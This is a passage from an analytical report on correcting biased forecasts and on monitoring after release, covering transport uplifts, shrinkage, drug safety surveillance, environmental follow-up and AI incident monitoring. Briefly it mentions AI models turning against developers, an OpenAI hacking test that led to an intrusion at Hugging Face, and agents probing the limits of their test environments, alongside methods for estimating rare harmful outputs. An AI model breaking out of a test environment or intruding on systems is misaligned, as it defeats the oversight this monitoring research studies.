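British officials have used such percentages, called uplifts, for over 20 years. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* offered a set for appraisers with no better evidence, based on a study of past projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002). Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, produced guidance specifically for transport. The Department for Transport later asked four academics to review the 2020 update. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, compared the department's cost uplifts with the average overruns in the new data:

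| Project type | Early stage: uplift | Early stage: measured overrun | Final stage: uplift | Final stage: measured overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44% | 48% | 3% | 22% |
| Rail | 66% | 56% | 4% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 66% | 55% | 6% | 28% |
| Buildings | 51% | 70% | 6% | 44% |
| IT | 200% | 69% | not compared | 42% |

The final-stage uplifts look small because the department adds them to estimates that already include any allowance for risk. If a road has a basic cost of £100 million and a risk allowance of £18 million, a 3% uplift gives £121.5 million, which is almost the same as adding 22% to the basic cost. An appraiser who added 22% to the £118 million would count many of the risks twice and get £144 million.

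The early 200% uplift for IT projects is harder to defend. De Reyck and colleagues wrote that it may no longer be accurate, "or perhaps never was". An appraiser who applied it to a project with the average overrun of 69% would forecast a cost 78% above the actual cost.

The reviewers also recommended setting budgets by the average overrun instead of the median. If a government gave many railways the median uplift of 19%, it should expect to overspend by about 9% in total, because a few very large overruns raise the average. The reviewers were also wary of Oxford Global Projects' averages, which leave out the top and bottom 5% of cases and so may understate the danger of extreme overruns.

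Appraisers can also use the wrong figure, because two tables in the 2020 update disagree about the average overrun in running costs. One gives 70% for roads and 1% for rail, and the other gives 23% for roads and 70% for rail. The first is probably right, since its figures average out to the combined overrun it reports.

### Evidence that uplifts improve forecasts

Oxford Global Projects concluded that reference class forecasting is more accurate than conventional methods, especially early in a project. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it supplies such forecasts and its data include Flyvbjerg's database, but some of the studies it cites are good evidence. In one study, researchers calculated uplifts from three quarters of 420 Turkish building projects and tested them on the rest. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design stage, but simple regression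 and another statistical method were more accurate afterwards. In a study of 56 construction projects, reference class forecasting was more accurate than two standard techniques, and it was most accurate when the reference class came from the same company.

Other studies provide much less evidence. Two found that British offshore wind farms would be more likely to finish within budget if planners raised the budget, but any increase would have that effect, even an inaccurate one. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large, similar projects. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a single large project, the Signalling Programme, for which the method was inaccurate, but one inaccurate estimate is weak evidence against a method meant to be accurate only on average.

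Tests on finished projects also can't show what happens when sponsors know an uplift will be added. De Reyck and colleagues suggested comparing the predictions made since 2004 with actual costs, and testing the new uplifts on projects left out of the calculation. They could not run these checks because the data were confidential.

### Choosing the class, and gaming it

The choice of reference class can decide whether a project looks worthwhile. On average, British rail projects fell short of their forecast benefits by 10%, compared with 25% worldwide, but overran their costs by 39%, compared with 30% worldwide. The £500 million railway has a corrected benefit-cost ratio of 0.87 with the worldwide figures and 0.97 with the British ones. A sponsor allowed to mix classes would get 1.04 by using the British figure for benefits and the worldwide figure for costs. Approvers should therefore fix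 the class before they see the proposal.

A narrow reference class resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 cases too few. It had only 18 British rail projects with cost data and 14 with benefit data, so it recommends using the worldwide rail figures. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for its claim that 20 to 30 cases are enough. AI developers are far short of 20 cases, since the study of OpenAI's deployment simulations covered only three releases.

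Using one correction for a broad class of projects can hide real differences between types of project. Oxford Global Projects combined bridges and tunnels because a statistical test found no significant difference between them, and recommends cutting the forecast benefits of both by 13%. But in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, bridges delivered 96% of their forecast benefits and tunnels 81%. If those averages are right, a 13% cut is too large for bridges and too small for tunnels. De Reyck and colleagues pointed out that a test on small samples can easily miss a large difference.

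Sponsors can also adapt to a known correction. If they expect approvers to cut rail benefits by a quarter, they can claim £1 billion instead of £750 million, which cancels the cut. A sponsor who does not pad the figures may then lose to one who does. Managers who know a generous cost allowance is available also have less reason to save money. Approvers could detect padding by recalculating the errors from recent projects. De Reyck and colleagues asked Oxford Global Projects to report whether the errors had changed over time.

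### Statistical shrinkage

An uplift changes every forecast in a class by the same percentage. But because approvers favour forecasts that happen to be too high, the most attractive proposals usually need the largest correction. Shrinkage provides this by pulling each estimate towards the average for its class:

corrected estimate = class mean + w × (estimate − class mean)

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of forecast errors)

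The weight w is close to 1 when forecasts are nearly perfect, so the correction barely changes the estimate, and close to 0 when they are mostly noise, because the class mean is then a better guess than the forecast.

Suppose an agency's bridges have an average benefit of £100 million, with a standard deviation of £30 million. Its forecasts are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of £40 million, so the weight on the forecast, w, is 900 ÷ (900 + 1,600), or 0.36. The agency approves a bridge with a forecast benefit of £180 million. The corrected benefit is 100 + 0.36 × 80, or about £129 million. If a better traffic study had halved the standard deviation of the errors and produced the same forecast, w would be 0.69 and the corrected benefit about £155 million. The same formula raises a harm forecast that is unusually low for its class.

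When the distributions are normal and the variances are right, the corrected estimates are correct on average whether they are high or low, so the option with the highest estimate no longer falls short of it on average. If the original forecasts are also biased, the agency has to remove the average bias first.

The World Bank's records show how much this correction can differ from a flat one. Returns fell by an average of 6 percentage points between appraisal and completion. Pohl and Mihaljek fitted a line to these data, and its slope of 0.44 corresponds to w.

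| Appraised return | After subtracting 6 points | From the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | 11% |
| 22% | 16% | 16% |
| 40% | 34% | 23% |

With the flat correction, the Bank would have rejected the first project at its usual 10% threshold, although the fitted line suggests it was worth approving. The third project's estimated return would still have been far too high. Even the better correction is imprecise for a single project, because appraised returns predicted later returns poorly.

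Few studies have directly tested this kind of adjustment. The 2020 review cites one study of a bridge and another of eight car manufacturing plants. In both, combining a project's own estimate with data from similar projects was more accurate than using either alone. The mathematical case for shrinkage is much stronger than the evidence from these tests, but it depends on knowing the variances, which requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

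### Registered forecasts

Many assessments of harm have no such record because they contain nothing that anyone could score. A scoreable forecast of harm needs to specify:

- the harm, with a numerical threshold if it is a matter of degree;
- the people or places it covers, and the period;
- a probability or an amount, and whether the amount is an average, a most likely value or a cautious upper estimate;
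- which protective measures it assumes;
- what would happen without the project;
- who will measure the outcome, and how.

At the Grouse Creek mine, reviewers called the chance of a harmful cyanide leak "very minimal". They could instead have given a number, such as a 2% chance that, with the liner and drains in place, at least one monthly sample from Jordan Creek would exceed the legal cyanide limit in the first ten years. Auditors could then have scored this forecast together with similar ones for other mines, though the leak that followed would not have proved it wrong on its own.

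Registering a forecast in advance, as OpenAI's researchers did for GPT-5.4, prevents anyone from quietly changing it later. Registration alone doesn't make a forecast more accurate, but scoring gives forecasters feedback. One study in the 2020 review followed 399 political forecasters. Those trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate, and the most useful part of the training was learning to use comparison classes and base rates. This is encouraging, though forecasting politics differs from forecasting a drug's side effects.

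For AI, feedback could come before release. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), proposes that regulators test how well developers can predict their own models' behaviour. In the main example, a developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then designs new tests of the same abilities with a wider range of inputs. It describes these tests to the developer, who must predict whether the model will pass each one. Supervisors make sure the developer cannot run the tests before predicting the results. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

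Raw accuracy would be a misleading way to score a developer's predictions. If a model fails 90% of the tests, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests checking whether the developer predicts better than a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into training it.

Chan also thinks underestimating a dangerous ability could do more damage than overestimating it. But if regulators punish only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. To prevent this, Chan proposes grading the reasoning behind each prediction and penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

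This proposal is untested, and Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be a simpler way to gain confidence. A developer could also predict the results of further tests well and still be wrong about real use. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an earlier discussion of the idea, warns that someone who can predict a model's behaviour on some tasks may still be unable to predict the behaviour people most want to predict, such as a model turning against its developers.

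### Extrapolating to rare events

A developer can test a few thousand prompts, but users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to close part of this gap. Their method relies on the variation in a model's responses. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that once produced a safe answer may still have a small probability, p, of producing a dangerous one.

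The researchers estimate p for each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a p of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% at the threshold for the top 0.1% of prompts in the test.

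Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands.

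The method was much more accurate in a smaller, more realistic test, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. For this test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information.

The forecasts tended to overestimate risk. Only 34% of those for the worst prompt were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues consider both methods biased, since an unbiased one should be too low about half the time. For a catastrophic harm, a developer might reasonably prefer overestimates. But in a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. The researchers never tested the method on deployments more than about 1,000 times the size of the test set, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.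 They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing needed. They created an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then sampled answers from that version. If it gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This technique, called importance sampling, makes it more practical to judge the whole answer instead of relying on a single harmful sentence, as Jones and colleagues did in their main tests.

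Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When they sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless-looking changes in wording also mattered, and one raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700.

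They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than predicting new requests because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request would have had versions in both groups. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this limitation. They send a model artificial prompts, keep the 10% that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts from those, and repeat. They used three rounds of selection to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). In the final group, 33.5% of prompts produced a response that long, so the estimate was 0.1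 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate rates in real use, so the figures do not forecast how often Claude's users will see such responses. Generating the prompts differently changed the estimates for open models by up to a factor of 100. Better sampling can find the rare failures in a given set of prompts, but developers still need a realistic set, which deployment simulation tries to provide.

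### Independent assessors

All of these methods can fail if the people applying them want a particular answer. The best evidence on assessors' incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would cost, which suggests that some auditors did not take them all.

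Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants in each region, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
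3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems also made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

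The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Random assignment and central payment should work fairly well for forecasts too, since they would stop sponsors from shopping around for the most favourable estimate. The repeat measurements are much harder to copy. Engineers in Gujarat could check a reading within a couple of weeks, but nobody can check a forecast of a railway's passenger numbers until the railway opens. Regulators could check the inputs sooner, for example by repeating a traffic count or a laboratory test of a mine's rock. They could also hold back part of the fee until the outcome is known, although for a slow harm that could take decades.

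Independence also addresses only one cause of optimism. The auditors in Gujarat probably knew, or could easily have found out, that their readings were false. An honest forecaster can still be overconfident or miss a rare harm.

### Forecasts that are already too pessimistic

Correcting every forecast towards pessimism would make some of them worse. Eight US vehicle safety rules have later estimates of both benefits and costs, and their forecast benefit-cost ratios were typically 1.6 times the later estimates. Dividing every forecast ratio by 1.6 would remove the average bias but hardly change the typical size of the errors. It would improve the forecasts for the third brake light, the two air bag requirements and head restraints, but worsen the other four, three of which were already too pessimistic. The forecast ratio for rear lap-shoulder belts, for example, was about half the later estimate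 and would fall to less than a third of it.

A general uplift on costs could lead approvers to reject worthwhile rules. It would be especially hard to justify for US federal regulations, because forecasts of their cost per unit were too high about as often as they were too low. It would also do harm where the assessor had already used a deliberately cautious figure, such as a P90 cost.

An uplift is most useful where past errors are large and mostly in one direction, as they are for rail passenger forecasts. Where errors are large but scattered, approvers would gain more from shrinkage or better data. In either case, they should keep both the original and corrected forecasts, because auditors will later need them to tell whether the correction helped.

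## What must be monitored after deployment, and does it correct the forecasts?

Keeping the original and corrected forecasts is useful only if somebody later measures the outcome. Most fields measure something after release, but usually to limit ongoing harm. They rarely compare the original assessment with what happened, so the people who write the next one learn little from the results.

Regulators can limit harm without knowing what was predicted before approval. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes a published case of an infant who developed severe low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA examined insurance records on children who took such drugs, then approved new label text about the risk. To score a forecast, it would have needed a predicted rate, the number of children treated and a reliable count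 of cases.

### How many users it takes to notice a harm

Suppose an assessor forecasts that a product will harm 1 in 10,000 users, but the true rate is twice that. If the forecast implies *E* cases, the monitor should expect 2*E*. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √*E* at the forecast rate and √(2*E*) at the true rate.

To keep false alarms to 5%, the monitor sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above *E*. To have an 80% chance of catching a doubling, the alarm must also be 0.842 standard deviations below 2*E*:

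*E* + 1.645√*E* = 2*E* − 0.842√(2*E*)

This gives √*E* = 2.84, so *E* is about 8 and the monitor needs about 80,000 users. It would expect eight cases if the forecast was right and 16 if the rate had doubled, and would raise the alarm at 13. (These formulas are approximate, and the exact chance of a false alarm is about 6%.)

| What the monitor is trying to detect | Users needed |
|---|---|
| A doubling from 1 in 10,000, with every case recorded | 80,000 |
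| The same doubling, with one case in ten reported | 800,000 |
| A rise of 20%, with every case recorded | 1.6 million |
| A doubling compared with non-users, whose rate is also unknown | 185,000 users and 185,000 non-users |

The sample size needed does not depend on the total number of users. A random sample of 80,000 is as informative about a billion users as about a million. A popular chatbot produces 80,000 replies within minutes, while a drug with 20,000 new patients a year would take four years to reach that many.

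The calculation for under-reporting assumes that the share of cases reported stays at one in ten. If it rises to two in ten, the number of reports doubles even though the product is no more dangerous. A larger sample would make this false alarm more likely. Monitoring many harms at once also produces false alarms. If monitors test for 100 harms at the 5% level, about five tests will raise a false alarm even if every forecast was right.

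### Drug safety: reports and required studies

The oldest way to monitor drugs is to let doctors and patients report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with more intensive searches for cases. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median rate, a monitor would need about 1.3 million patients to notice the doubling described above, and across the middle half it would need between 450,000 and 4 million. Under-reporting was only slightly lower for serious reactions, with a median of 85% in studies of particular drugs and reactions.

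No single multiplier can correct for the missing reports, because the share of reactions reported varies too much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of severe skin reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% suggests that the two sources were not counting the same events.

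The share of harms reported can also change over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, lists media attention, new legal requirements and the newness of a drug among the possible reasons. Voluntary reports are therefore useful for spotting unfamiliar harms, but not for checking a predicted rate. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) reports that outsiders have been able to search the FDA's reports in near real time on a new public dashboard since March 2026. This helps people find new harms sooner, but they still can't learn from it how many patients took the drug.

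Regulators can instead require the manufacturer to run a study after approval. In September 2024, companies had 1,636 such studies open in the United States, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. 70% were on schedule, but these included 616 that had not started and were not yet due to start.

Following all the studies required in one year is more informative. Of the 316 that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024 and were behind schedule on 24%. The FDA had released them from another 20%, for example because a study was no longer feasible. The agency's figures do not support its statement that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled.

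Studies in children have been especially slow. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 222 studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies completed 55% of them, but only 24% by the original deadline. New label text appeared an average of 5.7 years after the drug's original approval when the results led to approval for children, and 8.3 years after when they showed that the drug was not safe or beneficial for children. McGonigle and colleagues could not determine the reasons for the delays, so this doesn't show that companies held back bad news. But doctors who rely on labels will have learned about successes sooner than failures, so the record looks too favourable until the failures are added.

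The problem also occurs in Europe. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* followed cancer drugs approved with conditions in Europe and the United States. By December 2018, companies had met every obligation on time for only one European approval, compared with five of 17 American ones. The American figure is somewhat inflated, because the study counted an obligation as met on time if the FDA had released the company from it.

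### Drug safety: searching insurance records

The FDA also looks for harms itself, mainly in insurance claims. Its Sentinel System covered 128.7 million enrolled people in April 2024. Claims include people who took a drug and were not harmed, so analysts can calculate rates of harm, which they cannot do from voluntary reports.

From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal. In 17 other studies, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, reports 784 analyses since 2016 and 12 label changes. Many of the analyses had other purposes, such as tracking shortages, so dividing 12 by 784 does not show how often Sentinel finds a problem.

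Some of this work tests earlier forecasts. Alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome, can cut off blood flow to part of the bowel, and the FDA had restricted its use through a special safety programme because of such risks. Sentinel analysts measured how often this happened to women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020, and the rate was consistent with the one on the label. The FDA used this result, with other evidence, to end the programme. These women took alosetron while the programme was in force, so the rate could still rise now that the programme has ended.

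Sentinel also searches for unexpected side effects of widely used new drugs. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the results have largely matched the safety profiles seen in clinical trials. Two searches raised alerts, and the FDA closed both after a preliminary look. This is some evidence that trials do not miss many of the harms visible in insurance claims. But by December 2025 the FDA had run these searches on only eight products, and claims can miss symptoms that never lead to treatment.

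Sentinel is much less useful for testing the concerns that reviewers raise before approval. The FDA judged its main claims-based system insufficient for 165 of 187 such concerns from 2016 to 2021, mostly because claims lack clinical detail. A claim might show that a patient had a scan but not what the scan found. The FDA has to get evidence on these concerns from other sources, often a study by the manufacturer. The agency has been building a network that links claims to health records for more than 25 million people, which should help.

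Even when the data are adequate, answers can take years. When the FDA approved ustekinumab for Crohn's disease in 2016, it planned its own check of the risk of serious infection. The agency finished seven or eight years later and left the label unchanged.

### Environmental follow-up

Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1992 required follow-up programmes, where officials considered them appropriate, to verify the accuracy of a project's environmental assessment and determine whether the protective measures worked. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) describes how difficult it proved to verify the assessments' accuracy.

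Their main example is the Hibernia oil platform off Newfoundland, which had a monitoring programme intended to check social and economic predictions. Officials approved the project in 1986, before the Act. In 1997, Storey and a colleague compiled 86 predictions that seemed specific enough to test, but they could check only eight. Nobody had collected monitoring data for 67 of the predictions, and the data for the other 11 were inadequate.

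The employment forecasts show why monitoring has to continue for more than one year, since much of their error was in the timing. In 1990, the first year of the project, forecast employment was 215% above the actual level, a large overprediction of benefit (a log ratio of forecast to actual of +1.15). In 1994, the peak year, planners had forecast 2,265 jobs and there were 4,019, an underprediction (−0.57). An auditor who looked at only one of these years would have missed the error in the other direction.

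The monitoring data from the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan were of poor quality. The company had about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish from two decades of monitoring. But it had changed its method of testing fish three times, in 1982, 1984 and 1986, and discarded the data for 1989 and 1990 because of quality problems. Staff could not find the vegetation plots they had set up in 1979. A federal-provincial panel concluded that the programme did not meet professional standards.

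Noble and Storey conclude that follow-up should check whether a project meets its environmental objectives rather than verify predictions. They prefer what others call adaptive management, in which the developer tries a protective measure, monitors the result and changes the measure if it doesn't work. Design changes often make the original predictions obsolete anyway, as they did for 73% of predictions at a British steelworks.

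This is good advice for managing an existing project. A fishing community near a mine cares more about whether the fish are safe to eat than whether a consultant predicted the right concentration of metal. But following this advice leaves the next approver with no evidence about how far to trust a similar forecast. Reviewers could predict the chance that a project will meet each objective, then use the same measurements to manage the project and score the prediction.

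Adaptive management also depends on being able to fix the problems that monitoring finds. At the Grouse Creek gold mine, cyanide was still reaching the nearby creek five years after monitoring first detected it.

### Monitoring AI after release

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can often observe their product in use. OpenAI has used such observations to measure the misbehaviour rates it had forecast for some models. But a developer cannot tell from its logs whether a fraudulent email fooled its recipient. If another company builds a product on the model, the developer may not even know how people use that product.

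Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out these problems for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline before release, and how large a deviation from it should prompt a review. They disagreed about, or did not know, who should monitor the systems and who should act on the results. These are individual comments, so they cannot show how common each problem is, but a forecast is very hard to score if nobody has settled these questions.

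Outsiders mostly rely on databases of incidents. A workshop participant complained that these depend heavily on news coverage. Chen, Mylius and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly argues that raw counts do not show whether systems have become more harmful or more common. If recorded incidents double while use triples, the rate of incidents per use has fallen by a third, assuming that the share reported hasn't changed.

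Severity is hard to measure too. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After the researchers revised its instructions, one AI model agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. Using the model could make it cheaper to sort thousands of incidents, but the test covered only ten, and the experts' own agreement was low.

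Driverless cars are the main exception. Chen and colleagues note that mandatory reporting gives reliable incident rates per distance travelled. An auditor could compare these directly with the company's forecast, if it had made one in the same units.

New laws require more monitoring of other AI systems, but mainly to limit harm. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a similar duty. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, so they can check whether the systems still comply with the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to scoring forecasts because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, it makes monitoring part of the risk analysis.

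Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *A pragmatic classification framework* overlooks this law when it describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with mandatory reporting of AI incidents as of May 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report.

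Incident reports under these laws should reveal some failures that would otherwise stay secret. They will not show how often failures happen unless developers also disclose how much people use each model. Differences in definitions could also make the counts hard to combine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds inconsistent definitions, categories and reporting practices across the field, and proposes a common template.

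### What turns monitoring into correction

Monitors have to measure what the assessor predicted, using the same method. At Rabbit Lake, more than a decade of work produced few comparable data because the fish tests changed. OpenAI also could no longer fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after it improved its simulation. Developers should be free to improve a test, but they need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that auditors can convert results between them.

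They also need a denominator, such as patients treated, miles driven or replies sent. The denominator has to cover the same people as the cases. If a company counts harms among all its users but reports only the number of paying customers, the calculated rate will be too high.

Someone must be assigned to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, preferably someone with no stake in the result. For example, before the FDA requires a manufacturer to study a serious risk after approval, it must decide whether its own monitoring would be enough. If so, it does the study itself. By the end of 2024, it had taken on 26 serious risks this way and finished assessing 16.

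Outsiders need enough access to check the comparison. The Sentinel programme published the results of 221 analyses between 2022 and 2024, along with 39 code packages that other researchers can run on their own data. In AI, participants in the NIST workshops said that companies keep much of the relevant information private and have little incentive to report incidents.

Finally, the result has to change a decision. A company that forecasts harm to 1 in 10,000 users could promise in advance to pause new sign-ups and investigate if 13 or more of the first 80,000 are harmed. Without such a threshold, it can always find a reason to continue, as OpenAI did with the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A threshold can also let officials relax a rule, as the alosetron data helped the FDA do.

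To correct later forecasts, someone also has to collect the errors from many cases and give them to the people writing new assessments. British transport officials do this with their uplifts, though outside reviewers could not test whether forecasts had improved. Noble and Storey found little evidence that checking environmental predictions had improved the methods used to make them. There is good evidence that monitoring can reduce harm from products already in use, but very little yet that it improves later forecasts.

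### Cost, privacy and harms that come too early

Participants in the NIST workshops worried that thorough monitoring would be too expensive, especially if people had to review long tasks carried out by AI agents. Drug monitoring is also expensive. The FDA's current funding agreement with industry set aside $14 million for Sentinel's pregnancy safety projects alone. But scoring a forecast requires only a sample, whose size depends on how rare the harm is, not on how many people use the product. Any large company can therefore afford to monitor common harms. Monitoring is a greater burden for a small company, which might have to pool its data with others to get enough cases.

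Privacy is harder to protect. Chatbot conversations can contain medical or sexual details, and Rao, Keller and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity records could identify a user even without a name. Sentinel offers a partial solution, in which insurers keep their own patients' records, run the FDA's code on them and return only summary results. AI developers could do the same for outside auditors, although the auditors would have to trust that the logs were complete.

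The most serious objection is that some harms cannot be undone. In the example above, by the time 80,000 people have used the product, about 16 have been harmed, eight more than the forecast implied. That may be acceptable if the harm is a rash, but not if it is a death. If even one occurrence would be a disaster, monitoring outcomes cannot reveal the risk in time to prevent it. Some releases are also permanent. A workshop participant described AI models with publicly downloadable weights as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

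A staged release helps with harms that appear quickly and in proportion to use, because it limits how many people are exposed before the first results arrive. It does little about acid drainage that starts 20 years after a mine opens, or about a model that anyone can copy on the first day. For these harms, approvers must rely on precautions taken before release and on early warning signs, such as acid forming in test piles of rock or an AI agent probing the limits of its test environment. Approvers need thresholds for these warning signs as well as for injuries, and they need the warning-sign thresholds earlier.
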